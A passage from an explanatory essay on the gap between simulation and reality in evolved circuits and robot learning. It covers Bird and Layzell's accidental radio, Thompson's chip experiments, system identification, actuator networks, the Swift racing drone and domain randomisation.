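Here $a$ is the amplitude of the output and $f$ its frequency, each averaged over 20 readings taken 100 microseconds apart. The lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings are $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, so their ratio is 1 for a perfectly steady signal and smaller for an unsteady one. The expression in brackets is largest at the target of 25 kHz and falls to zero at 0 and at 50 kHz. A converter between the motherboard and the computer turned frequency into voltage at a constant rate $k$. It gave 3 volts at 25 kHz, so $k$ is 0.12 volts per kilohertz. For example, a steady signal at 20 kHz would score 2.4 for its frequency.

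Of 20 runs, 10 produced real oscillators, which came within 1% of the target frequency with an amplitude of at least 0.1 volts. Bird and Layzell say these were the first oscillators evolved on hardware to reach their target frequency. Some other circuits also scored highly but did not oscillate stably. An oscilloscope, which plots voltage against time, showed that their output was only 0.01 to 0.05 volts and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The circuits could still score highly because the signal only had to stay steady for the 2 milliseconds that a set of readings took.

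The formula helps to explain why this scored so well. If amplitude is counted in volts, as the frequency term is, a perfect frequency is worth 3 points and an amplitude of 0.1 volts adds only 0.1. A 0.05-volt signal picked up from outside that happened to be at 25 kHz during the test would score 3.05, while a real oscillator with an amplitude of 0.1 volts would score 3.1. The reward for noise presumably mattered most at the start, when it favoured amplifiers, and an amplifier needs only a suitable outside signal to earn the larger reward for frequency. Layzell had taken one precaution against outside signals, a 60 Hz cut-off that kept circuits from earning frequency points with the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply, but he had not anticipated signals from computers.

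To receive radio waves, a circuit needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current, since a short aerial supplies very little. The metal tracks printed on the motherboard served as the aerial, and the input was an open switch, connected to the tracks, with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. Bird and Layzell confirmed the high resistance through an odd side effect. When someone moved a hand close to one of these circuits, its output voltage rose and stayed up until the person moved the hand away or touched an electrical earth.

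This evidence is good for the sensitive input but indirect for the radio. Bird and Layzell write that "it seems" some circuits had amplified radio signals, but they don't report switching the computers off to see whether the signal vanished, or how many of the ten unsuccessful runs ended with such a circuit. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes one strange circuit, while Bird and Layzell's paper describes several. An editing error in the 2003 paper by Bird and colleagues made it sound as if people had designed the aerial. The journal printed "We achieved this" and later corrected it to "The circuits achieved this".

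### What else the circuits depended on

The ten real oscillators were almost as hard to explain as the radios. When Layzell replaced their transistors with others of the same type, the frequency changed by as much as 30%, or 7.5 kHz, although the originals had been within 0.25 kHz of the target. He also simulated the circuits with all the stray capacitance he expected in the real ones, but the simulated circuits did not oscillate. Bird and Layzell think the switches almost certainly played an important part, but nobody could probe inside them.

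Some circuits from earlier experiments worked only while the oscilloscope used to measure them was plugged in, because its internal resistance of 10 million ohms gave current a path to ground. Layzell tested this explanation in a standard circuit simulation with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, and the simulated circuit worked.

Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, but they didn't need the iron to run. They worked again with the iron on or off, but only if the computer set the switches again in their original order. Bird and Layzell infer that the circuit depended on some initial condition, such as a charge left behind by that sequence. Unplugging the iron probably sent a tiny jolt through the power supply, despite heavy filtering, and knocked the circuit out of a state it could not return to by itself.

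No simulator of the time would have included the soldering iron or the order of the switches, and few would now. Engineers design circuits so that such things make no difference, so they leave them out of the simulation. A search that doesn't have to follow the design rules can produce circuits in which they do make a difference, so that reason for leaving them out no longer holds.

### Can a simulation produce a new sensor?

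Bird and Layzell use the evolved radio to argue that it is "practically impossible" to simulate the evolution of a new kind of sensor. The programmer must specify how each environmental influence changes the simulated sensors, and must leave out whatever looks irrelevant so that the simulation doesn't take too long to run. This limits the search to interactions the programmer specified before it began. Bird and Layzell count a sensor as new only when the device, rather than the experimenter, determines which of the countless disturbances around it becomes a useful signal.

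Bird and Layzell know of only one earlier device that meets this standard. In 1958 Gordon Pask, a British cybernetician, demonstrated a dish of ferrous sulphate solution with several small platinum electrodes. When he passed a limited current through the dish, threads of metallic iron grew between the electrodes. A thread conducts better than the solution, so it carries more current and keeps growing, while a thread that carries no current dissolves. Pask rewarded improvements in the dish's behaviour with more current, which allowed more thread to grow, but he never specified what shape the threads should take. Their growth also responded to vibration, temperature, magnetic fields and the chemistry of the solution. In about half a day he had an "ear" that could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. He grew other dishes that responded to magnetism or acidity. Bird and Layzell give no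 figures for how reliably any of them worked, so Pask's ear supports little beyond the claim that such a device is possible.

According to Bird and Layzell, three conditions made both devices possible: the devices were physical, their parts had no fixed function, and those parts responded to many kinds of influence. Most robots don't meet the second condition, even those that learn entirely in the real world. Each sensor on a Khepera robot, for example, gives one of 1,024 readings, and each motor has 81 speed settings. Bird and colleagues compare these to letters of an alphabet. Learning can combine them into unexpected words but can't add new letters. A robot may still discover physics that a simulator lacks, such as the support it gets from leaning on a real wheelchair, but only through the sensors and motors its designers gave it.

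Part of the argument is true by definition. If a new sensor is one that no experimenter provided for, and a simulation contains only what an experimenter provided for, then no simulation can produce a new sensor. This doesn't settle whether a simulation could produce the radio. A programmer doesn't have to list every interaction, because many follow from general laws. A program that solved the equations of electromagnetism for the motherboard, the transistors and a nearby computer would contain the aerial even if the programmer had never thought of one. Bird and colleagues call it an open and controversial question whether a purely computational process can produce new basic elements of this kind.

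Simulating these circuits in full would still be impractical. Thompson notes that a full description of his chip would need coupled equations for every piece of metal, oxide and treated silicon in it. A description of the radio would also need to include the layout of the circuit board and the emissions of the computers in the room. To test hundreds of thousands of candidates, a programmer would have to simplify the simulation, and would most likely leave out the computers first.

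The missing physics can be very simple, as it was in the oscilloscope case. Adding one resistor to represent the oscilloscope made the simulated circuit work, so the only difficulty was knowing to include it. Nobody had a reason to do that before the physical experiment. Afterwards it was easy, and a search in the improved simulator could have found the same circuit. The tone discriminator and the oscillators are harder cases. Their discoverers knew roughly what was missing and added stray capacitance, but the simulations still did not work. Perhaps the values were wrong, or perhaps the effect was something else altogether. "Practically impossible" is too strong for some of the circuits that Bird and Layzell describe, but may well be right for others.

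### Physical searches can overfit too

Training on a real device did not produce the oscillator Layzell had asked for. The search produced a radio that would presumably stop working in a room without computers, and its frequency was unsteady even in the original laboratory. The search exploited a flaw in the score, just as the Khepera controller exploited noise-free turns. Both the score and the test conditions were still simplified versions of what the experimenter wanted.

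In the doctoral thesis *Evolution of circuits in hardware and the evolvability of artificial development*, Kuyucu (2010) says that circuits evolved on real hardware are guaranteed to work, but also that this kind of evolution can cause reliability problems. Both statements can be true if the guarantee covers only the device and conditions of the test. The laboratory is a different environment from the one where people use the circuit, so selecting the best of many candidates in the laboratory introduces its own optimisation bias.

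Thompson tested how temperature affected the tone discriminator. During evolution the chip's temperature had stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C, and the final circuit worked perfectly across that range. He warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At 43 °C the output dropped briefly to 0 volts during the 10 kHz tone, and at 23.5 °C it jumped briefly to 5 volts during the 1 kHz tone. These small faults came from a shift in the frequency at which the output switched.

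He also loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip, where the cells were nominally identical. The circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations the search had restored perfect performance. When Thompson and Layzell later tried the circuit on another chip of the same model, it performed worse there too. The circuit did depend on its chip, but much less than in the popular story, where it fails anywhere else. The oscillators, with their shifts of up to 30%, are a better example of extreme dependence.

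Almost twenty years later, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) found a similar exploit when they repeated this kind of experiment on a modern chip. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, they too tried to evolve an oscillator with a given frequency. A small processor counted how often the output voltage rose past 2 volts in one second, and the score depended only on how close the count came to the target. The pulses did not have to be evenly spaced, and the winning circuit held its output high and let it dip at irregular intervals, about the right number of times per second. It reached the maximum score, although its rate later strayed from the target by as much as 100 Hz.

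### Evolving on many chips at once

One way to keep a search from adapting to particular test conditions is to vary them. In the 1997 paper, Thompson planned to score every candidate circuit on about ten chips at once, taken from different batches, held at different temperatures and run at different supply voltages. A circuit that relied on one chip's peculiarities would then do badly on the others. This is domain randomisation with real chips instead of simulated ones, except that Thompson would choose the conditions deliberately rather than at random.

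Thompson pursued the idea in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998), and with Layzell in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). Whitley and colleagues describe the apparatus, which Thompson called the Evolvatron, as a way to expose circuits to a set of controlled conditions while they evolve.

A circuit that works on all ten chips can't depend on an accident of one of them, so testing on many chips rules out some of the solutions that made the method interesting. The search can still find circuits that use effects common to every chip of the type, and these may be effects that no simulator includes. Bird and Layzell similarly argue that constraining the search makes circuits easier to understand but removes possible advantages of unconventional design, including new sensors.

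Thompson expected that it might even be easier for evolution to generalise than to specialise, though he warned that he could not expose the circuits to every combination of conditions. Real chips have one advantage over simulated ones, which is that nobody has to know how they differ, because the differences are already in the hardware. But ten chips on one bench share the room's radio signals and perhaps the power supply, so a circuit could depend on those and still pass every test.

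The same circuit can run at noticeably different speeds on different chips. Whitley and colleagues designed an oscillator by hand, as a ring of cells that each trigger the next, and loaded it onto four chips of the same model at room temperature. It ran at 9.365, 9.503, 9.538 and 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%. Because the circuit was not evolved, the spread comes from the chips themselves. This variation also slows physical evolution. Uploading one candidate took about 3.5 seconds, and the team could not save time by dividing a population among several chips, because a candidate's score would then depend partly on which chip it ran on.

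Work of this kind also slowed down because researchers lost the ability to control chips at the level of individual configuration bits. Thompson's chip came with public documentation of what each bit did, but its maker, Xilinx, discontinued it, and manufacturers began to encrypt their configuration formats. Whitley and colleagues could resume the work only because engineers had reverse-engineered the format of a cheap modern chip. Whitley's group acknowledges that other researchers blame the decline on slow testing and the difficulty of scaling up to larger circuits.

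Testing on physical hardware would be too slow for robots. At 30 seconds per trial, Thompson's 250,000 tests would take a single robot nearly three months of continuous running. His chip also reset itself electronically before each test, and no configuration of its cells could damage it. A humanoid that lifts patients would have to be physically reset between trials, and a bad trial could damage it.

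### Training physical neural networks with the hardware in the loop

A more efficient method keeps the physical device in the training process but uses a model to decide what to change. Engineers apply it to physical neural networks, which calculate using physical processes such as light passing through an optical circuit or current flowing through adjustable resistors. If they trained such a network entirely in a computer model and copied the settings to the device, errors would accumulate from one layer to the next because the model never matches the device exactly. In hardware-in-the-loop training, the device processes each training example, and the training program measures the output.

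The difficulty is to know how to adjust the settings. An ordinary neural network learns by calculating how much the output would change if each setting changed slightly, and a physical device doesn't supply these slopes. In one version, physics-aware training, the output comes from the device and the slopes come from the model. For one setting $w$ and one desired output $y^{*}$, the adjustment is

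$$
w \leftarrow w + \eta \left( y^{*} - y_{\text{device}}(w) \right) \frac{\partial y_{\text{model}}}{\partial w}
$$

where $\eta$ controls the size of the step. Suppose the model predicts an output equal to $w$, the real device delivers 30% less, and the desired output is 1. Training in the model alone would choose $w = 1$ and get 0.7 from the device. With the device in the loop and $\eta = 1$, the program measures the shortfall of 0.3 and raises $w$ to 1.3, which gives 0.91. The next adjustment gives 0.973, and the output keeps approaching 1. The model's slope is wrong the whole time, but it points in the right direction, and that is enough.

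This needs far fewer physical tests than evolution, because the program can use each measurement to adjust every setting at once. But it is much less likely to discover anything like the radio. If the model leaves out an effect, its slope for that effect is zero, so the program does not try to strengthen it. A model of Layzell's motherboard without radio waves would show no benefit from connecting a track to an open switch. Hardware in the loop can correct for physics the model lacks, as it does for the missing 30%, but the model still determines what to try next. Layzell's search made random changes and kept those that raised the measured score, so it could use the aerial without any model of one.

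## Experiments on making simulators more accurate

Thompson and Layzell tested every candidate on the real machine, but most robotics teams can't. Instead, they record the machine for a few minutes or hours, use the recordings to correct the simulator, and then train in it. A corrected simulator usually predicts the recordings better, but that doesn't prove that policies trained in it work better. The best evidence comes from ablations, in which researchers remove one correction, train again and compare the results.

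### Fitting the constants

The simplest method, system identification, keeps the simulator's equations and adjusts the constants in them. For example, suppose an arm pushes a block along a table at 1 metre per second and then stops, so that the block slides on alone. The team records the arm's commands and the block's position. In the simulator, friction slows the block at a constant rate $\mu g$, where $g$ is 9.81 metres per second squared and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, which the team doesn't know. A block released at speed $v$ then slides a distance

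$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

The real block stops after 17.0 centimetres. The team replays the recorded push in the simulator with a guess of $\mu = 0.2$, and the simulated block slides 25.5 centimetres. With $\mu = 0.4$ it slides 12.7 centimetres, and with $\mu = 0.3$ it slides 17.0, so the team keeps 0.3. In practice, teams compare the whole path and let an optimisation program look for the value that minimises the replay error

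$$L(\mu) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{t=1}^{R}\left(\hat{x}_t(\mu) - x_t\right)^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the recorded position at step $t$, $\hat{x}_t(\mu)$ is the simulated position at the same step, and $R$ is the number of steps.

The procedure is the same for a robot with dozens of unknown constants. In *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation*, Hong and Zhang (2026) moved a simulated robot and a real one in the same direction for the same length of time, then adjusted the simulated joints' controller settings and force limits to make the two motions match. They had to tune the settings separately for each model of robot hand.

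System identification can't correct a simulator that uses the wrong equation. Suppose the table is oily and friction is proportional to speed. The real block might then slide 50 centimetres when released at 1 metre per second and 100 centimetres at 2 metres per second. In the simulator, doubling the speed always quadruples the distance. If the team fits $\mu$ to the slower push alone, $\mu = 0.10$ matches its stopping distance perfectly, but the simulator then predicts 200 centimetres for the faster push. The best compromise for the two distances, $\mu = 0.19$, gives 26 and 106 centimetres. More recordings won't fix this, but the team will be able to see from them that no value of $\mu$ fits.

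Schneider, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks*, modelled PAMY2, a robot arm with four joints, each moved by two artificial muscles that pull on tendons. The muscles are tubes that shorten when compressed air fills them, and their force depends on their recent history as well as their current pressure. The team wrote equations for the muscles, the tendons and their friction, and fitted 37 constants by minimising the replay error over 0.6-second stretches. The resulting model was still substantially less accurate than a neural network trained on the same recordings.

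The fitted constants were probably compensating for errors in the equations, which may explain this result. All eight muscles are the same commercial product, but the fit multiplied the force of one by 0.90 and that of another by 1.97, a larger difference than is likely between identical muscles.

### Learning how the motors behave

Seven years earlier, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, had replaced the most troublesome equations, those for the actuators, with a neural network. Their robot, ANYmal, has four legs and 12 joints and weighs about 32 kilograms. When the policy outputs a target joint position, software converts it into a torque, then a current, then a voltage. The motor turns a gearbox, which stretches a spring that moves the joint. An earlier physical model of this actuator had nearly a hundred parameters. The rest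 of the robot consists of stiff links on good bearings, which textbook mechanics describes well, so the team did not change that part of the simulator.

The actuator network predicts a joint's torque from its velocity and its position error, which is the difference between the commanded and actual positions. It receives both quantities for the present and for 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. The recent history helps it infer quantities that no sensor measures, such as the speed of the motor inside the actuator. To gather data, the researchers made the robot's feet trace waves of varying size and speed while they pushed the robot. Less than four minutes of data was enough, because 12 joints, each read 400 times per second, gave them more than a million examples. Sensors in the joints measured the torques that the network was trained to predict.

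On recordings held back from training, the network's average error was 0.74 newton metres, compared with 3.55 for an ideal actuator model, which delivers any requested torque instantly. When trained policies walked the real robot, the errors rose to 0.97 and 5.74, so the network's error was about a sixth of the ideal model's. The simulator was again most accurate for the kind of movement in its data.

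The team then ran the ablation on the real robot. They trained one policy with the ideal actuator model and another with a detailed analytical model, which included the actuator's control code and delays that they had spent more than a week tuning by hand. The training procedure was otherwise the same. Neither policy could take a step without falling. The legs shook violently, which Hwangbo and colleagues attributed to inaccurate delays in the models.

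The policy trained with the actuator network ran for five minutes without failing. A second policy, trained for speed, reached 1.5 metres per second on the robot and 1.58 in simulation. The robot's previous record was 1.2. A third policy got the robot back on its feet from all nine fallen positions the team tried.

This is strong evidence that the actuator model mattered, but not that it had to be exact. The same policies kept working for more than three months, while the team added about 2 kilograms of equipment and fitted a new drive with a spring three times as stiff. The robot still walked with this drive, even though the simulator modeled it incorrectly. Perhaps only the large timing errors made policies fail. The team had also trained its policies on 30 versions of the robot with randomly varied masses and dimensions, which may have helped them tolerate the new parts.

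### Muscles without torque sensors

Many robots, including PAMY2, have no torque sensors, so a network can't learn from measured torques. Schneider and colleagues trained one on joint positions alone, which they call a generalized actuator network. The network estimates the torques from recent positions and commands. A standard simulator then computes where those torques would move the arm in the next 2 milliseconds, and training adjusts the network to bring that position closer to the recorded one.

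The error in position is related to the error in torque by

$$q_{t+1} - \hat{q}_{t+1} = \Delta t^2\, M(q_t)^{-1}\left(\tau_t - \hat{\tau}_t\right)$$

Here, $q$ and $\hat{q}$ are the recorded and simulated joint positions, and $\Delta t$ is the length of a step. $\tau_t$ is the torque that would have reproduced the recording in the simulator, and $\hat{\tau}_t$ is the network's prediction of it. The mass matrix $M(q_t)$ describes how strongly the arm resists acceleration in its current pose. The same torque error therefore moves a light part of the arm further than a heavy one, and errors at two joints can add up or cancel out. Unlike training on torques, training on positions takes these effects into account.

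The team recorded 1.4 hours of random movement, trained the network, and replayed 800 new movements in the simulator. After one step, the position error was 6% lower than with a similar network trained on torques calculated from the recordings. After 500 steps, or one second, it was 32% lower.

They then trained policies for three tasks and tested each on the real arm 100 times. The arm had to move to a given pose, swing a ball on a string into a cup, and return table tennis balls fired by a machine. To discourage policies from exploiting the model's errors, the team trained five networks and picked one at random at every simulated step. The policy lost reward when the five networks' torque predictions differed and when it changed its commands abruptly. The table shows how removing or weakening each part affected performance at table tennis.

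| Training method | Returned | Too long | Too short | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Networks trained on torques | 75 | 0 | 13 | 12 |
| No penalty for disagreement | 82 | 1 | 12 | 5 |
| One network instead of five | 83 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Weaker penalty for abrupt commands | 54 | 16 | 8 | 22 |

The more accurate simulator raised the return rate in table tennis by 21 percentage points. It made little difference in the other two tasks, and the torque-trained version was the most precise at reaching a pose, with an average error of 1.01 degrees. Schneider and colleagues think table tennis benefited because a slight error in the racket's position can send the ball far from its target.

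The largest drop, 42 returns, came from weakening the penalty for abrupt commands, a change that didn't alter the actuator networks. The training recordings contained mostly smooth movements, so a jerky policy took the simulated arm into situations the networks had never learned. The confidence intervals for these success rates cover only the variation between trials, so some of the differences may come from luck in training. The team didn't test a policy trained with the 37-constant model, so the only evidence against that model is its prediction error.

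The ball-in-a-cup policy still failed in two common ways. Sometimes the string wrapped around the arm. The simulated string passes straight through the arm, so the policy could not learn to unwind it. At other times the ball bounced out of the cup, which Schneider and colleagues also attribute to how the ball and string were simulated. A better muscle model would fix neither problem. The arm also changes over months as tendons stretch and 3D-printed parts deform, so the team has to record new data and retrain the networks periodically.

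### The Swift racing drone

A residual model is added to an existing simulator and learns only the simulator's errors. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, used two residual models to train Swift, an autonomous drone that raced human champions. Swift had to fly a 75-metre lap through seven gates using only its own camera and motion sensors. The simulator was already unusually detailed, with drag fitted to real flights, the quirks of the commercial flight controller, and the drop in battery voltage under load.

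The first residual model corrected the drone's simulated acceleration. The second adjusted the simulated drone's estimates of its own position, speed and orientation to match those in real flight, which drift partly because fast motion blurs the camera images. To measure both errors, the team flew an early policy around the course three times, for about 50 seconds in total, while external motion-capture cameras recorded the drone's true movements.

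For acceleration, the correction is a simple sum:

$$a_{\text{corrected}} = a_{\text{sim}}(s, c) + a_{\text{res}}(s, c)$$

Here $s$ is the drone's state, $c$ is the thrust that the policy commands, and $a_{\text{res}}$ is an estimate based on the five most similar moments in the recordings. Because the sensing errors were too random for a fixed correction, the team fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can generate many different plausible patterns of error, and trained the policy to cope with them. This second round of training took 20 million simulated steps, after 100 million in the original simulator.

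Swift won 15 of its 25 races. It beat Alex Vanover in five of nine, Thomas Bitmatta in four of seven and Marvin Schaepper in six of nine, and it set the fastest race time by half a second. Four of its ten losses came from collisions with the opponent, four from collisions with a gate, and two from flying more slowly. Swift's advantages included a shorter reaction delay, 40 milliseconds compared with about 220 for expert pilots. But its corrections applied to one course, and its vision could fail if the lighting changed. The pilots had also practised on that course for a week, but they could cope with changes in lighting and often carried on after a crash.

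The races show that the whole system worked, but not how much the residual models contributed, because no uncorrected version took part. Kaufmann and colleagues ran their ablations in simulation, comparing Swift's method with a policy trained without corrections, a policy trained with domain randomisation, and a controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. All four completed the course in a simple simulator with perfect sensing. When the team added realistic aerodynamics or sensing errors, only Swift's method could complete even one lap.

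This comparison favours Swift, because the simulated sensing errors came from the same statistical model that Swift had trained with. The team acknowledged the problem and repeated one of the tests after giving the other methods access to that model. The other methods then got further around the course, but only Swift finished it reliably. Even so, the test shows which method works best in the team's own model of reality, and the ranking might be different in a real flight. Hwangbo's ablation is more convincing because the policies that lacked the correction fell over on a real floor.

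The correction for sensing may have mattered more than the correction for dynamics. The policy that flew the three recording runs had trained in the uncorrected simulator, but it received its position from the motion-capture cameras. Errors in the simulated dynamics evidently didn't stop it from flying the course. A second round of recording and correction changed the simulated lap time by only about 0.02 seconds, so there was little left to gain from more data of the same kind.

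A residual model is less useful outside the conditions it was trained on. On the oily table, a team could record slides at 1 and 2 metres per second and learn corrections that make the simulator right at both speeds. Those corrections would be little help in predicting a slide at 4 metres per second, while a simulator with the right friction equation would predict it without any new data. Swift could rely on local corrections because it flew the same course every time.

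### Correcting the action instead of the outcome

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish residual models that change the simulator's output from those that change its input, the robot's action. In the earlier example of the arm whose motors deliver 20% less movement than the simulator predicts, a correction to the output would reduce the movement by a fifth after the simulator computes it. A correction to the action would multiply each command by 0.8 before the simulator carries it out. With either correction, a policy learns to command a movement of 12.5 centimetres to move the arm 10.

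The survey describes two ways to use action corrections. Hanna and colleagues put the correction into the simulator and then trained the policy there. Christiano and colleagues trained the policy in the uncorrected simulator, then learned a model that translates each simulated action into the real action that would have the intended effect. For the weak arm, the model would turn a command to move 10 centimetres into a command to move 12.5. This avoids retraining the policy, but the policy isn't trained on the real motors' limits. If the arm can accept commands of at most 10 centimetres per step, it can't carry out the translated command, and the policy hasn't been trained to handle that.

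One advantage of correcting actions is that every movement still goes through the simulator's physics. A learned change to the simulator's output might leave a hand inside a table, which a change to the motor command normally can't do. For the same reason, action correction can only produce effects that some command could cause in the simulator, so no adjustment to PAMY2's muscle commands would make the simulated string catch on the arm.

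### Building scenes from images

A simulator also needs a model of the robot's surroundings. Developers can build one by hand, or reconstruct a real room from photographs and video and train the robot in the copy. Aljalbout and colleagues divide the reconstruction into geometry, physical behaviour and appearance. Software can infer an object's shape from pictures taken at several angles, and newer methods produce a complete 3D model from one photograph using what they have learned about other objects. Neural rendering can reproduce the scene's appearance from viewpoints that no camera recorded.

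Joints are harder to reconstruct. A video of a closed cupboard may not show whether its front swings or slides, or how far it opens. The survey describes reconstruction as particularly difficult when the joint doesn't move during the recording. Some recent methods use large pretrained models to infer joints from images or video, but their results still differ considerably from the real objects.

Mass can stay hidden even when an object moves. A video of the sliding block would reveal its friction coefficient, because the block slows at the rate $\mu g$. The mass doesn't appear in that expression. A heavier block presses harder on the table and meets more friction, but it also takes more force to stop, and the two effects cancel. To find the mass $m$, the robot has to push the block with a known force $F$ and measure the acceleration $a$:

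$$m = \frac{F}{a + \mu g}$$

If the friction coefficient $\mu$ is 0.3 and a push of 5 newtons accelerates the block at 2.06 metres per second squared, the block has a mass of 1 kilogram. A single photograph gives neither the friction nor the mass. The simulated plastic bin in *SO-101 Bench* was much heavier than the real one, an error that could have occurred even with a perfect scan of the bin's shape.

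When developers can't measure properties such as weight and friction, they can vary them in training. Hong and Zhang took the shapes of their objects from 3D models and tracked the objects' positions with a depth camera, but chose their weight and friction at random.

Recordings can also replace simulated physics for any motion the robot can't affect. In the table tennis simulator, Schneider and colleagues replayed one of 100 recorded ball flights until the ball touched the racket, and simulated its motion only after that. The recordings contained the real tracking system's errors, so the policy learned to deal with them. This worked because the arm can't change the ball's path before hitting it. Replaying recordings wouldn't work for the ball on its string, because every movement of the arm changes where that ball goes.

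### The case against more accuracy

Some roboticists at the humanoid robot company Apptronik and the University of Texas at Austin think the pursuit of accuracy has gone too far. In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue that it can make learning harder and tie a team to one simulator.

Morgenstein and colleagues describe a problem they call simulator lock-in. Simulators calculate contact and motion differently, so constants fitted in one may be wrong in another. Once a team has carefully tuned one simulator, it may not have enough engineering time to repeat the work in another, and its research is then limited to what the first simulator can do.

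The network for PAMY2 is probably tied to the simulator it was trained with, although its developers don't discuss this. It learns whatever torques make that simulator reproduce the recordings, so it also compensates for the simulator's own mistakes. ANYmal's network learned from measured torques, so it doesn't depend on a simulator in this way. But retraining a network for a different simulator doesn't always take long. Schneider and colleagues can train one of theirs in about 25 minutes, and they could reuse the same recordings.

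The argument about learning applies mainly to large robots. Reinforcement learning starts with random commands. In a light robot, random target positions for the joints make the legs stutter, and the stuttering soon develops into steps. A heavy robot needs stiffer control to hold itself up, which means a higher gain $K_p$, the torque that a joint applies for each unit of position error. Morgenstein and colleagues estimate that the gain must grow in proportion to the robot's mass times its height. If every dimension grows by a factor $c$, mass grows by $c^3$, while the greatest torque that the motors can supply, $\tau_{\max}$, also grows by about $c^3$. This gives

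$$K_p \propto c^4, \qquad \tau_{\max} \propto c^3, \qquad \frac{K_p}{\tau_{\max}} \propto c$$

A robot twice as tall needs 16 times the gain but has only eight times the torque. The same random change in target position therefore takes twice as large a share of its motors' available torque, so the motors reach their limits quickly and the robot learns little from each attempt. Lower gains make learning easier, but policies trained with them transfer poorly. The calculation assumes that designers enlarge every part equally and keep the same gear ratio. They can choose other motors and gears for a large robot, so the real penalty for size may be smaller.

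The team's solution for Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo, uses two simulators. In IsaacLab, they trained a walking policy with a simplified robot that had low gains, no joint friction, no delays, and no limits on torque or speed. At the same time, they trained a second network to predict the robot's next joint positions, body pose and foot contacts. They then trained a new policy in MuJoCo, using an accurate model of Apollo that they had checked against the hardware, and rewarded it for following the movements that the second network predicted. According to the team, this policy can run on the real Apollo without further training.

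Morgenstein and colleagues report no success rates on the hardware, and they don't compare the policy with one trained in MuJoCo from the start. The Apollo case therefore can't show whether the accurate simulator had hindered learning, or by how much.

Defenders of accuracy can also point out that the final policy came from the accurate simulator, whose accuracy required extensive system identification. The simplified Apollo left out delays and torque limits, much like the ideal actuator model that made ANYmal fall at its first step. The case supports using an easy simulator first and an accurate one afterwards, a much weaker claim than its title suggests.

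A team might also make early learning easier without a second simulator. Hwangbo and colleagues found that strong penalties for effort taught ANYmal to stand still. They began training with most penalties at 30% of their final strength and raised them gradually, so the robot learned to walk first and to walk efficiently later. Developers could try changing torque limits or joint gains gradually in the same way. That would address the learning problem but not lock-in, and a team that wanted features found only in IsaacLab would still need a way to transfer its results there.

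## Experiments on policies that tolerate the gap

Correcting a simulator helps only with errors that somebody has measured. Researchers can instead train a policy that works despite the simulator's errors. The most common method is domain randomisation, which the ANYmal team used in a small way when they varied the simulated robot's masses and dimensions.

Developers first choose which parameters to vary, such as friction, mass and motor delay, and set a range for each. At the start of every training episode, the program draws a value from each range and runs the simulator with those values. The policy usually doesn't receive the values as input, so it has to cope with whatever it gets. The training program then adjusts the policy to raise its average score over many episodes. If $\xi$ is one set of parameter values, $p$ is the distribution it comes from and $M_\xi$ is the simulator with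 those values, the aim is to find

$$\pi_{\text{DR}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[ J_{M_\xi}(\pi) \right]$$

### Average case and worst case

A policy with a good average can still do badly in some of the simulators. Robust control, an older branch of engineering, instead looks for the policy with the best score in its worst simulator. If $\Xi$ is the set of all the parameter values considered, the aim is

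$$\pi_{\text{robust}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\; J_{M_\xi}(\pi)$$

The two aims can favour different policies. Suppose a robot has to push a box to a marked spot, and the floor's friction coefficient might be 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. One policy pushes fast and the other carefully, with these success rates:

| Policy | Friction 0.2 | Friction 0.4 | Friction 0.6 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
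| Fast | 40% | 96% | 98% | 78% | 40% |
| Careful | 68% | 72% | 70% | 70% | 68% |

If the three floors are equally likely, domain randomisation picks the fast policy, while robust control picks the careful one. The fast policy is probably better for moving laundry, and the careful one for moving anything breakable. If the developers instead drew the slippery floor in more than about 48% of episodes, and the other two equally often, the careful policy would have the higher average.

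When a simulator has dozens of parameters, the worst combination is hard to find. Adversarial training uses a second agent to look for it. In a method by Pinto and colleagues, which Aljalbout and colleagues describe, an adversary learns to apply the disturbances that destabilise the main agent, while the main agent learns to withstand them. A trained adversary can push at the worst moment, which random pushes rarely do. But if the adversary is too strong, the main agent trains for conditions harsher than any it will meet. A compromise is to draw simulators at random and train mostly on those where the agent scores lowest.

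### OpenAI's robot hand

The best-known test of domain randomisation comes from *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), by Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI. They trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a requested orientation, and gave it a new target each time it succeeded. A trial ended after 50 successes in a row, or when the hand dropped the block or took more than 80 seconds over one target.

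The team calibrated the simulator and then varied its parameters around the calibrated values. They multiplied masses by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, surface friction by 0.7 to 1.3, and joint damping by 0.3 to 3. They slightly changed the direction and strength of gravity. They added rough versions of effects that the simulator lacked, including slack in the motors, delayed commands, small random forces on the block, and position markers that the tracking cameras briefly lose.

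The policy's median trial reached the maximum of 50 in simulation but only 13 on the real hand, where the ten trials ranged from 1 to 50. To find out what the variation contributed, the team trained four more policies with parts of it removed. They tested all five on the real hand, alternating between them in case the hand changed during the experiment.

| Left out of training | Median successes | Lowest | Highest |
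|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 1 | 50 |
| Sensor noise | 8.5 | 1 | 45 |
| Variation in physics | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Added effects | 2 | 0 | 16 |
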